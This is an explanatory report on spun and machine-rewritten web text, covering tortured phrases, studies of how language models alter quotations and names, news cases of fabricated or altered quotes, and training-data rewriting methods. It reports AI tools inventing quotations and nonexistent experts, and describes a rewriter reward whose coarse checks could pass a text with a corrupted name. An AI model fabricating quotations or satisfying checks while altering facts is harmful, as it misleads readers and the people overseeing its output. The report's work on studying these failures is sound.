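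The large page count also misses old-fashioned synonym spinning. Visokay and colleagues treat any Open Pangram flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake, so a flagged spun article from 2019 would count as a false alarm. This makes sense for a study of language models, but it means their figure doesn't measure the share of reworded pages. There is little data on spinning beyond Zhang and colleagues' 2014 finding that 52% of the English content pages on abused wikis were spun, and those wikis were far from a representative sample of the web.

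The newspaper audit comes closest to counting rewordings by language models. Russell and colleagues looked for articles that appeared more than once in their collection. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the near-exact duplicates as AI-generated, but 14.3% of the articles that were similar without being identical. We would expect this difference if some papers were using AI to reword stories from elsewhere. Together with the 6.7% rate for all duplicates, these rates imply only about 760 AI-labeled near-copies, or 0.4% of the articles in the audit. Some of those are probably weather reports, because one publisher's weather alerts appear 404 times among the duplicates and that publisher uses AI for much of its weather coverage. But the method finds a rewording only if the original is also in the collection.

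Two studies of whether machine-made text is less accurate used different methods and got different results. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text makes the web less factually accurate, but they tested for a web-wide trend, which could easily miss errors in quotations. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles by hand and found at least one false claim in 41 of the 100 that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, compared with 5 of the 100 it had labeled human. The two sets of articles may also differ in subject and kind of newspaper, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

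Made-up quotations were among the typical errors. Most of the quotations in a *Suncoast News* report on a public meeting did not appear in the transcript. Many were similar to what people had said but used different words, so strictly speaking they were altered rather than made up.

A quotation labeled as AI-written can still be accurate. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on individual quotations of more than 50 words. Of the AI-flagged articles with quotations that long, 76% had at least one that looked human-written. The *Calexico Chronicle* printed a quotation with signs of AI writing in an article that otherwise looked human-written, probably because the source had sent the reporter a statement written with AI. Such a quotation is accurate if the newspaper printed the statement unchanged.

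### What passes the training filters

Nobody appears to have published a count of how much of a finished training corpus is machine-made. The nearest evidence comes from He and Govindan, who discarded every page that failed the quality rules of Dolma, an open corpus for training language models, before they judged a site. The rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation and reject pages with a lot of repetition, too many bullet points or too few common English words.

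Every page used in their site counts had passed those rules. At 15 pages from each of 8,526 machine-dominated sites, simple filtering would have let about 128,000 pages from these sites into a training corpus, most of them presumably machine-made. About 85% of recent pages with enough English text passed, compared with 79% of pages from 2014, so the rules are not rejecting more of today's web. The published figures don't give separate pass rates for machine-made and human-written pages.

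Filters could even raise the machine-made share. Developers often remove short documents, and in Visokay and colleagues' estimates long pages contain AI text about twice as often as short ones. Dropping pages under 150 words would raise the overall share from 23.6% to about 26%, and keeping only pages of 300 words or more would raise it to 30%. These figures assume, as their model does, that Open Pangram is equally sensitive at every length. Restricting a corpus to English would also raise the share, while including older snapshots would lower it, because those from before 2022 contain almost no text from language models.

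The main uncertainty is how the trained quality classifier, which runs after the simple rules, affects the share of machine-made text. It may remove a lot of thin, repetitive AI content, or it may score fluent machine prose above clumsy human writing. Running a detector on the same pages before and after the classifier would show which.

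## Originals beside spun copies: damage to names and quotations

Site owners who spin other people's articles don't publish the originals beside the copies. Researchers have instead inferred the original terms from odd phrases in the copies, or run sentences through spinning software themselves.

### Working back from tortured phrases

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) describe in *Tortured phrases* how they came across such phrases by accident. They noticed strange terms in new papers, searched for those terms, and found other strange terms in the papers that came up. Someone who knows the field can usually, but not always, work out the original. "Innocent Bayes" has to be naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, but "haze figuring" could be cloud, fog or mist computing, which are different things.

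They first suspected translation software or language models. Then they typed the correct terms into SpinBot, and it produced the tortured versions. The results varied from run to run. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" or "computerized reasoning". One run left the proverb "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" unchanged, while another turned it into "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals". A quotation that is correct in one spun copy of an article can therefore be wrong in another.

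In a first count on May 25, 2021, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov searched Dimensions, a database of scholarly publications, for 30 tortured phrases. The journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. They estimated that it had accepted around 500 questionable articles, but they based that number mainly on how quickly the articles were accepted, not on their wording.

The Problematic Paper Screener now runs this kind of search with a much longer list. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the screener had 6,545 known phrases and had flagged 18,582 documents. Each document had at least five different tortured phrases, which protects against chance matches. Publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) reports a scan that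 found tortured phrases in 6,583 papers from a single publisher, the engineering society IEEE. A person still has to confirm each flag. Besançon, for example, expects the screener to flag his own essay because it quotes so many tortured phrases.

These counts show that a lot of spun text got past peer reviewers, but they cover technical terms, and there is much less evidence on names.

### Names that consist of ordinary words

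Spinning leaves some names intact. "Naive Bayes" becomes "innocent Bayes", which keeps the surname, and in Besançon's example, "Lyme disease" becomes "Lyme sickness", which keeps the name of the town. Bayes and Lyme are probably missing from the spinner's dictionary.

Paraphrasing tools do more damage to names that are also ordinary words. Cabanac and colleagues reproduced part of one suspicious paper's reference list, in which one entry credits a work to "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song". The names look like synonyms substituted for the surname Song. Elsewhere the paper attributes a work to a Kiyoshi Erwang, but its reference list names that work's author as "T.D. Chaudhry, Gauche". Cabanac and colleagues could not identify the cited works, so their real authors are unknown.

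Another paper in the same journal contains reworded abstracts of other studies, which can be compared directly with the originals. One abstract reported how accurately software had sorted Turkish tweets. The reworded version keeps all five percentages to the second decimal, but it is no longer clear what the last two refer to. "Random forests", a machine-learning method, became "arbitrary timberland". In the second abstract, "convolutional neural networks (CNN)" became "Cable News Network (CNN)". The paper also names two delivery companies as "FedEx and Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS)". In the last two cases, the software seems to have kept the abbreviation and wrongly expanded it into the name of something else that exists.

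Clausse and colleagues tested this more systematically. They took 135 terms that have an abbreviation from two social-science thesauri and ran them through SpinBot, which altered 121 of them, or 90%. Their list of known bad phrases includes these:

| Correct term | Tortured version |
|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | World Exchange Association (WTO) |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Communities for infectious prevention and anticipation (CDC) |
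| Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) | Non-administrative associations (NGOs) |
| Pedagogical content knowledge (PCK) | Academic substantive information (PCK) |

The 90% figure is probably too high for names in general. Long terms give a spinner several words to replace, and some of the 135 terms were concepts, not organizations. A one-word company name such as Gazprom would be much more likely to survive unchanged.

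The abbreviation exposes the damage because SpinBot has no synonym for "WTO" and leaves it unchanged, while "World Exchange Association" would shorten to WEA. Software can therefore find the error without the original by comparing a phrase's initials with the letters in the brackets after it. This check misses synonyms that start with the same letter as the original word, and it misses "Cable News Network (CNN)", where the wrong name has the right initials. It also doesn't help with people's names, such as "Helen Swamp", because they rarely come with an abbreviation.

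Clausse and colleagues then searched the literature for the 121 altered terms and found 543 documents. Another 107 matched one of 42 tortured phrases from the social sciences already on the screener's list. They discarded dead links, paywalled papers, papers on purely technical subjects and documents without any tortured abbreviation. That left 26 problematic papers, each with one to six of the listed phrases. They found one more paper in a separate search of 760 articles in an education journal.

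The third search covered SSOAR, a German repository with 87,233 social-science documents. The researchers found none of the known phrases there, so they used software to flag any abbreviation that did not fit the words before it. They checked 5,048 of the 9,322 flagged cases by hand and found five problematic documents, about one for every thousand flags checked.

Most of the flags were wrong because abbreviations often don't follow the English word order. "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)" is a correct translation, but the letters come from the French name. "Hypothesis of Rational Expectations (REH)" has the usual words in a different order. Social scientists also use both "civil war" and "internal war" as proper terms, and the researchers at first took one for a spun version of the other. The repository had so few spun papers that even a moderate error rate made wrong flags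 outnumber correct ones. A model developer who deleted every page with a mismatched abbreviation would mostly delete good pages.

Newer software may also remove the mismatch between an abbreviation and its spelled-out name. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, two raters compared scientific abstracts with rewrites by language models. Both independently noted that some rewrites use an abbreviation without defining it. If a page uses "WTO" without spelling it out, there is no mismatch to find.

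### Ten quotations and two spinners

The best side-by-side test of quotations comes from *Spinning words as disguise* (Reagle and Gaur, 2022), which examined whether commercial spinners could reword quotations to hide who wrote them. People who study online forums sometimes quote posts about health or abuse, and anyone can find the writer by pasting such a quotation into a search engine.

The researchers chose ten quotations from a Reddit forum, all from discussions of posts whose writers had labeled them fictional. They ran each quotation through Spin Rewriter and WordAi, mostly at the default settings. For Spin Rewriter, they picked the most cautious option, which is described as using only synonyms that are "definitely correct".

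All 20 versions differ from the original, so neither tool left a single quotation intact. Almost every change replaced a single word. About half of the results still mean roughly what the person wrote. Among the others are these:

| Original | Spun version | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| I told her to stop coming around | I told her to stop occurring | Spin Rewriter |
| She has her boundaries for a reason | She has her borders for a factor | Spin Rewriter |
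| you should have made your opinion known | you must have made your viewpoint known | Spin Rewriter |
| to confirm my suspicions | to verify my feelings | WordAi |
| taking things | doing matters | WordAi |

The third row is the most worrying for quotations. The commenter was criticizing someone for keeping quiet, but the spun version implies that the person spoke up. The spun version is grammatical, and a reader who saw only that would have little reason to doubt it.

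Reagle and Gaur also asked 19 people to compare the two tools on three of the quotations, judging how well each hid the source and how faithful its wording was. Spin Rewriter got 24 votes and WordAi 14, with 19 for "equivalent". These votes measure only which tool people preferred, so both could still have damaged the meaning.

The researchers searched Google for each of the 20 spun versions, and the first page of results included the original for only three. Two of these were versions of the same sentence, which had few replaceable words. The third was Spin Rewriter's version of another sentence. Searching for WordAi's version of that sentence didn't turn up the original, apparently because WordAi had changed "new thing" to the awkward "new item".

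People were no better than machine paraphrasing at hiding the source of a quotation. Eighteen participants each reworded three of the quotations by hand, and Google searches led back to the original for seven of their 54 versions, compared with none of the six machine versions of the same quotations.

This success makes quotations harder to verify, because a search for a spun quotation can fail to find the original even when the wording is close. News quotations should be easier to trace than the test passages, because a reader can also search for the speaker and the subject. The test has other limits. Its passages were short and named no people, and the researchers entered them without quotation marks, so a spinner that leaves quoted text unchanged had no chance to do so. Search engines have also changed since 2021.

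### When a language model rewrites once

Language models damage quotations too, but they do much less harm to names. The 11 commercial rewriting tools that Wang and colleagues tested reworded most of the quoted passages, but together they changed or dropped only 14% of the names of people and organizations and 12% of the numbers. One tool lost none of the 23 names, while two lost eight.

Shortening a text removes many more names. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), a model rewrote news articles and on average kept only 52% of the named entities, such as people and places. The articles shrank from 231 words to 139. The researchers read ten of the rewrites and judged that nine had kept the key facts well enough for their purposes, so many of the missing names were probably minor.

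*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) starts from the seemingly opposite observation that a rewrite keeps most names, numbers and quotes. Its test for copied news measures the share of names and quoted passages in a report that are missing from an earlier one. A low share suggests a copy. The two studies are compatible because a model can drop half the names in an article without adding any new ones. The test identified copies just as well when it used names alone, without the quotations.

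A test like this cannot show whether a rewrite is accurate. As *Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out, two reports can contain the same names and make opposite claims. If a rewrite swapped the speakers of two quotations, every name would still be there, but both quotations would be misattributed.

### Rewriting the rewrite

An article may be rewritten several times, as when one site rewrites a story and another site rewrites the result. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case. They had small language models translate 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, they broke the new version into separate facts and checked these against the original.

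One article began with a lorry driver who received a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version that went through Thai, this is what became of it:

- After 2 rounds it was still nearly right, but a single slab had caused "damage" to the car.
- After 10 rounds a bus had received a $50,000 fine.
- After 50 rounds the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.
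- After 100 rounds the compensation went to a small car.

The number 50,000 was still there after every one of the 100 rounds, so a check for the number alone would have missed the changes to the currency, what the money was for and who got it.

Thai was the worst intermediate language. On news articles, the stronger of the two main models lost facts less than a quarter as fast with French, a more widely used language, as it did with Thai. The researchers also had models repeatedly reword 30 news articles in English, with instructions to keep the full meaning. Accuracy fell there too and had not levelled off after 100 rounds. Using several models in the same chain made the decline worse.

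A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify details helped with the translations. So did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the speed of the decline probably doesn't apply to the best models of 2026.

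*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and counted names and quotations separately. The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about library renovations in a city called Riverside and marked 26 details in it. They gave the model the article with an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

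On average, 8.8 of the 26 details were left at the end. Some kinds lasted much longer than others:

| Detail | Number in the article | Still present after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100% |
| Organization name | 1 | 50% |
| Dates | 4 | 35% |
| Names of people | 3 | 25–50% |
| Quotations | 2 | under 25% |

Half of the quotations were gone within one to three steps. The rest may not be exact, because the researchers tracked each quotation by a short phrase, such as "turning point".

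The percentages for places and organizations each come from a single name, "Riverside" and "City Council", so they are weak evidence about names in general. The instruction also asked for a summary rather than a rewrite, and the model mostly deleted text, cutting the article to about 50 words. A deleted quotation can't mislead anyone about what a person said, although the claim in it may remain without the speaker's name.

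Models can also change how sure a speaker sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how language models change expressed certainty when they rewrite a text. Replacing "may" with "is" inside a quotation would keep every name and number but commit the speaker to a stronger claim. Lowering the temperature did not solve this problem, unlike the factual errors that Mohamed and colleagues studied.

### Nonsense and plausible mistakes

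Readers can tell that "World Exchange Association" and "stop occurring" are errors, even if they don't know what the original said. Fluent errors are harder to notice. The bus with the $50,000 fine, for example, could pass for a real news item. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model changed the building name "Champlain Towers South" to "Champlian Towers South", which looks like an ordinary typing mistake. Their software did not count this error because it checked only the names of people and organizations.

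Readers may even trust a text more when it is fluent. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either original texts or versions relayed through 100 steps. Readers rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished but recalled the facts less accurately.

The difference between the two kinds of software isn't perfectly sharp. A spinner produced the plausible "must have made your viewpoint known", and Cable News Network is a real organization. A language model could plausibly replace a speaker's name with that of another real person, but none of these experiments counts how often that happens. Wang and colleagues put changed and missing names in the same category, and Ghafouri and Ferrara checked only whether a detail was still there. The best-documented damage from language models is to the words inside the quotation marks.

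Careful phrasing does not remove a plausible error once it is circulating. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, gave four recent models a mix of accurate and false accounts of the same events and had them write short articles over several rounds. Each round's articles became part of the material for the next in one version of the experiment, while outside material replaced them in the other.

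By the fifth round, the share of articles containing the complete false claim was 7.3 percentage points higher when the models read earlier output, while the share endorsing it was 8.3 points lower. The models repeated the error more often but more cautiously, for instance by attributing it to someone without settling whether it was true. The setup favored falsehoods, since the outside accounts contained three false versions for every correct one.

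One of Liu's practice cases was a quotation from a named speaker with some of the words altered. In at least some of the tests, later articles repeated the altered words less often when they were removed from the earlier articles. For the twelve claims in the main experiment, the same treatment made little difference, probably because the outside accounts kept supplying the error.

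## Case reports: wrong quotations on rewritten news sites and in print

People reading the news don't have the original source beside each quotation. To catch a wrong quotation, someone has to become suspicious and look for the source, and that person is often a reader or the person misquoted.

The errors are altered quotations, misattributions, corrupted names and outright inventions. Rewording alone can cause the first three, since each starts from something correct. An invention has no original, so a synonym spinner can't produce one, but a language model can, even when asked only to reword an article.

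### The "useless" obituary

Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player for the Boston Celtics and Orlando Magic, died in September 2023. Microsoft's news portal MSN ran an obituary with the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The obituary came from Race Track, a publication whose articles MSN republished. Readers complained on social media, and MSN took it down.

Tangermann, in *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player “Useless”*, showed that the obituary follows a TMZ Sports story almost sentence by sentence. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, found an even closer match on the small website TalkBasket, whose story itself resembles TMZ's. He compares the two in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*:

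| TalkBasket | MSN |
|---|---|
| Brandon Hunter dead at 42 | Brandon Hunter useless at 42 |
| his selection as the 56th overall pick | his choice because the 56th general decide |
| he played in 67 games | he performed in 67 video games |
| a career-high of 17 points | a career-high of 17 factors |

Nobody has admitted to rewording the article, and MSN declined to answer Seife's questions, so the rewording is an inference, but nothing else would plausibly explain such a close match. Early reports attributed the rewording to AI. Seife attributes it to an old-fashioned article spinner, which fits better because chatbots already wrote grammatical English in 2023.

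The obituary that a user copied into the forum post *Brandon Hunter useless at 42* (2023) is a poor example of a damaged quotation, because it contains no direct quotations. It correctly credits the news of the death to the Ohio coach Jeff Boals, but says he "introduced" it rather than announced it.

Other articles that MSN ran at the time had worse errors in names. NYU Langone Medical Center became "Langone Medical Heart". A business story referred to "Normal Motors" and the "United Auto Staff", meaning General Motors and the United Auto Workers. Race Track also profiled a "Corridor of Fame" football player called "Pleasure Taylor". Even a reader who can undo the synonyms may identify the wrong person. Tangermann took the player to be the Hall of Famer Joy Taylor, but she is a sports broadcaster, and her brother Jason is the Hall of Famer.

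### BNN Breaking and Global Village Space

The evidence of machine rewording is more direct for BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site that claimed 10 million monthly visitors. Two former employees told The New York Times (*It Looked Like a Reliable News Site*, 2024) that they had uploaded other outlets' articles to an AI tool, which paraphrased them for BNN to publish. Staff checked the results at first, but the tool was soon producing hundreds or even thousands of stories a day, far more than they could check.

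Outsiders had noticed the copying earlier. A January 2023 analysis, quoted in Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham*, found that many of BNN's articles appeared to be mildly reworded from mainstream news sites. Another researcher reviewed more than 1,000 BNN stories and concluded that a quarter came from five sites, including Reuters and the BBC.

BNN's best-known error was illustrating a story about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct with a photo of Dave Fanning, a radio presenter who had nothing to do with the case. The original article didn't name the defendant because a court order prohibited it. An employee confirmed that a chatbot had paraphrased the article, but the paraphrase didn't contain the error. BNN added the photo, and The New York Times presumes that AI software picked it to match the words "prominent Irish broadcaster".

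A lawyer complained on LinkedIn that BNN had invented quotes from him, and he believed that an opinion column was the source. If he was right, BNN's tool may have reworded a passage from the column and put the result in quotation marks, which would make this an altered quotation. BNN removed him from the story and backdated it to before the column appeared. Anyone who uses dates to decide which of two similar pages is the original would then pick the copy. Another BNN story, about a literature festival, included a panelist who did not exist, which is an invention regardless of the software's instructions.

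NewsGuard (2023), a company that tracks misinformation, found a leftover chatbot message in one article that the Pakistani site Global Village Space had taken from The New York Times. The message was about trying "to rewrite the article to make it Google-friendly".

In November 2023 the same site reported that Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist, Moshe Yatom, had killed himself and left a note blaming the prime minister. *Proliferating news sites spew AI-generated fake stories* (New Straits Times, 2024) reports that NewsGuard found significant similarities to a 2010 article on a satirical website. The machine rewording is only inferred in this case. The satirist had invented the psychiatrist, but the new version presented the story as news and left out its satirical source. A rewrite can therefore mislead readers badly even when it keeps the names intact.

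### Staff members who do not exist

In June 2026, *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None of them works at EFF, and EFF says none of them exists. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published quotes from a sixth, "Executive Director Jared Cohen".

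These quotations probably weren't based on real ones. Links in a Techdirt repost show that one of the articles was about an Alabama man missing in Japan and another was about a 3D model of a video game character. The original stories, if there were any, probably didn't quote an EFF expert. News-USA Today may have reworded the rest of those articles, but nobody has matched them to originals, and EFF leaves open whether the site uses AI.

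EFF had described similar cases in September 2025. In one, the technology site WinBuzzer had published a quotation attributed to EFF's Corynne McSherry, with a link to an article she never wrote. An earlier WinBuzzer post had a bogus quotation attributed to EFF's Eva Galperin, also with a dead link. Both quotations used the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card". WinBuzzer's editor-in-chief, who had written the posts, admitted that the quotations were bogus and that he used AI tools for research and citations. His admission shows that AI was involved, but not that it had reworded anything.

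Other outlets did not explain their errors. WebProNews quoted Galperin in July 2025, although she had never spoken to the site. In September it attributed a statement to McSherry, citing a Verge article that doesn't seem to exist. The Arabian Post quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF, whom nobody at EFF could remember, and removed the article when EFF complained.

### Paraphrases inside quotation marks

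The clearest examples of a machine paraphrase becoming a false quotation come from respected news organizations, which admitted what had happened.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations attributed to the developer Scott Shambaugh. One, beginning "As autonomous systems become more common", does not appear in his blog, the supposed source, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh said that he had never spoken to Ars Technica and had not said or written those words. The reporter, Benj Edwards, explained that he had pasted the blog post into ChatGPT after another tool refused to process it. He ended up with a paraphrase and mistook it for the original, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

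Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls the quotations "fabricated". By Edwards's account, they were altered, since ChatGPT had a real text to work from. The difference matters for this report because any software that paraphrases a blog post can alter quotations in the same way.

Two months later The New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as saying that "turncoats" who had joined the Liberals should "resign their seats tonight". A reader named Iris looked through his March speeches, couldn't find the remark and asked the reporter about it on Bluesky the day after publication. The paper corrected the article more than two weeks later. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) prints the replacement quotation, which comes from a speech Poilievre gave in April: "constituents should be able to petition to throw them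 out".

A New York Times reporter had used an AI tool to find recent remarks by Pierre Poilievre. The tool returned a link to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript, but the paper says the text was a summary. The resulting quotation was much harsher than Poilievre's actual words. It also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

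### Wrong quotations in a printed book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters had reviewed. The reporters checked them by asking the people quoted:

- The journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words attributed to her.
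- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book were not in it and were also wrong.
- Meredith Broussard recognized her own words, but they came from a 2023 radio interview, not from the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- Lee McIntyre had used the first part of a quotation but not the second, though he found it consistent with his views.

In October, Rosenbaum (2026) wrote in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations in his book had failed scrutiny. He had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he writes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. Some of the 26 may therefore be reworded versions of real statements. The book had gone through more than 4,000 tracked changes and five rounds of editing, which caught dead links and quotes without a source but missed some errors that read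 well.

The book gives the errors a more credible-looking source, though it is not a case of web spinning. An author who copies the Swisher quotation from an obscure website may have trouble defending it, but one who copies it from *The Future of Truth* can cite a publisher and a page number, and an editor who checks the citation will find the words on that page. Rosenbaum has corrected the quotation in a new edition, but the copies already sold still contain the error.

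### Sorting the errors

| Kind of error | Example | Evidence that a machine reworded the original |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | Shambaugh in Ars Technica | Reporter's own account |
| Altered quotation | Poilievre in The New York Times | The paper's statement |
| Altered quotation | McIntyre in Rosenbaum's book | Inferred; the author admits using AI |
| Misattribution | Broussard's interview credited to her book | None; the words are unchanged |
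| Corrupted name | "Langone Medical Heart", "Normal Motors" | Inferred from the synonyms |
| Outright invention | The EFF staff on News-USA Today | None; no known original |
| Outright invention | Swisher in Rosenbaum's book | None; no known original |

A quotation counts as invented only until someone finds an original. If an interview turned up in which Swisher said something similar, the quotation attributed to her would count as altered instead.

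The corrupted names come from spun articles on MSN, and the altered quotations come from people who used a chatbot for research or writing. The lawyer's quotation is the only one that a site rewording articles in bulk may have altered, and that case is poorly documented. Such sites may still misquote people without leaving a record. Newspapers publish corrections that explain their errors, but BNN deleted all its stories in April 2024.

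### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

The case reports can't show how often quotations are wrong, because they provide neither the number of wrong quotations nor the number of all quotations on comparable pages. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of the main AI mistakes in news and asks readers to send in any that are missing, so the list's length depends on how many people are looking. The Hunter obituary got attention because it was absurd, and the Poilievre quotation because one reader searched through his speeches. Even Rosenbaum's count of 26 can't be turned into a rate without the total number of quotations in his book. The book has more than 400 citations, but a citation need not involve a quotation.

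### Who repeated the errors

Several of these errors spread beyond the pages where they first appeared. WinBuzzer's editor repeated the false McSherry quotation in two later stories, in July and August 2025. Full Fact's *Claim Benjamin Netanyahu’s psychiatrist took his own life* describes screenshots of the article about the psychiatrist circulating on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian linked to BNN stories, but the links don't show that they repeated an error. None of these reports describes an independent outlet or an AI assistant presenting one of the altered quotations as genuine. Audits of AI assistants count wrong quotations in their answers, but those counts don't show that a quotation came from a page like these.

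The cases also don't prove that any model was trained on the pages. A researcher could check Common Crawl's index to see whether its crawler saved a BNN story before BNN deleted it, but not whether a developer's filters kept the story. The most famous errors are also poor test cases, because Tangermann and Seife both print the garbled Hunter text beside the original. A model that recognizes "useless at 42" as a mistake may have learned that from them.

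Even when a model's error exactly matches one on a web page, the model may not have learned it there. When Seife asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter, it mentioned a "Brandon Hunter Foundation" for underprivileged youth. He found no record of such a charity, but an obituary on a site called Kanwasinews9 also mentioned it, describing it as "a non-profit employer" that helped "deprived children". ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned about the foundation from that page, because Hunter had died only days before. More probably, someone had asked a chatbot for an obituary, received the same invented charity and run the text through a spinner.

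## Web pages reworded on purpose for training

Model developers also reword web pages themselves, by having a language model rewrite pages from a crawl and adding the results to the pretraining data. Because developers make this text for training, no detector is needed to find out whether it reaches a model. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites projects that have done this rewriting at a scale of trillions of tokens.

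Developers reword web pages for training mainly because good text is scarce. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Recycling the Web* that filters often discard up to 99% of a crawl. A model also gains less and less from training on the same pages more than about four times. Rewriting can make some of the discarded pages usable and give the model new versions of the pages it already has.

### From paraphrasing to recycling

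Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced an early method, WRAP, in 2024. Its prompt is a single request for a "diverse paraphrase" of a paragraph in high-quality English like Wikipedia's.

ReWire, the method in *Recycling the Web*, gives the rewriter much more freedom. The prompt presents the web page as a draft by an AI assistant. The rewriter, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first works out what the text is for and how an expert would approach it, then writes an improved version. The prompt asks it to take details from the draft "whenever they are useful" and to make the result no shorter than the original. A classifier then scores the rewrites, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

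*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a web page that listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. ReWire turned the list into an essay and added material that was not on the page, covering the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, three named battles and the resignation of Winston Churchill. Much of the added material is historically accurate.

RePro was a response to this problem. Yu and Xiong prompt the rewriter to delete menus, advertisements and other clutter, paraphrase the rest and add nothing. They also train it to stay close to the original, which lets them use a much smaller model. Rewriting 72 billion tokens took 727 hours of processor time, including the training, compared with 63,360 hours for ReWire. Their later method, SynPro, also turns pages into questions and answers (*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound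 Scaling*, Yu and Xiong, 2026).

| Method | Rewriter | Task | What keeps the rewrite close to the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 7 billion parameters | Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | The prompt |
| ReWire | 70 billion | Treat the page as a draft and improve it | The prompt |
| RePro | 1 or 4 billion | Remove clutter and paraphrase the rest | The prompt and three tests during training |
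| SynPro | 1 billion | The same, plus questions and answers | The prompt and the same tests, with a separate judge for the answers |

(The size for WRAP is that of the model Yu and Xiong used when they compared the methods.)

About 82% of ReWire's rewritten text and 63.5% of RePro's comes from pages that would otherwise have failed the quality filter. The model trains only on the rewrites of those pages, so if the rewriter changes a quotation, the page's original wording is missing from the training data. SynPro always keeps the originals and adds new rewrites of them in each of about three rounds, so an altered quotation would appear in the data along with the correct one, possibly in several versions.

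Recycling could also help spun pages pass the quality classifier, because a rewriter can make their clumsy prose fluent. The rewritten pages could still contain corrupted names such as "Helen Swamp". In one of RePro's examples, a badly formatted page about a job interview question rose from the bottom 5% of the pool to the top 3% after rewriting. None of these papers tests rewriting on spun pages, so this is only a possibility.

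### How a rewriter earns its reward

RePro trains its rewriter by reinforcement learning. The rewriter produces eight versions of a page, each version gets a reward, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

3 × (quality of rewrite − quality of original) + similarity + structure + length.

The quality scores come from DataMan, a small model that grades a text out of 5. Each of the other three terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails:

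- For similarity, the rewrite needs a BERTScore of at least 0.65. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using vectors from a language model, and averages the similarities.
- For structure, a language model judges whether the rewrite keeps the format of the original, such as paragraphs or a bulleted list.
- For length, the rewrite can be at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

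An exact copy of the page gets a reward of 3, one point for each test, and so does a rewrite that fails all three tests but gains a full point of quality. The rewriter learned to do well on all four measures. Its average BERTScore was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the same model without this training.

The tests are still far too coarse to protect a name. Take a 200-word article that mentions Helen Marsh once, and a rewrite that calls her Helen Walsh. Suppose the other 199 words have an average similarity of 0.75, and "Walsh" gets no credit at all. The score is then

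(199 × 0.75 + 0) / 200 = 0.746,

which is comfortably above 0.65. At least 27 of the 200 words would have to go completely unmatched before this rewrite failed. The real calculation is a little different, because the vector for each word also depends on the words around it, but "Walsh" would normally get some credit for resembling "Marsh", so the true drop could be even smaller. Since the test is pass or fail, the rewriter also gains nothing by raising its score from 0.746 to 0.75.

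The other tests don't catch the wrong surname, which leaves the length and format unchanged. The structure judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore meaning and a worked example in which a record passes even though the name "Alice" has become "A." DataMan does grade accuracy, but it receives only the rewrite, in which Helen Walsh is as plausible as Helen Marsh.

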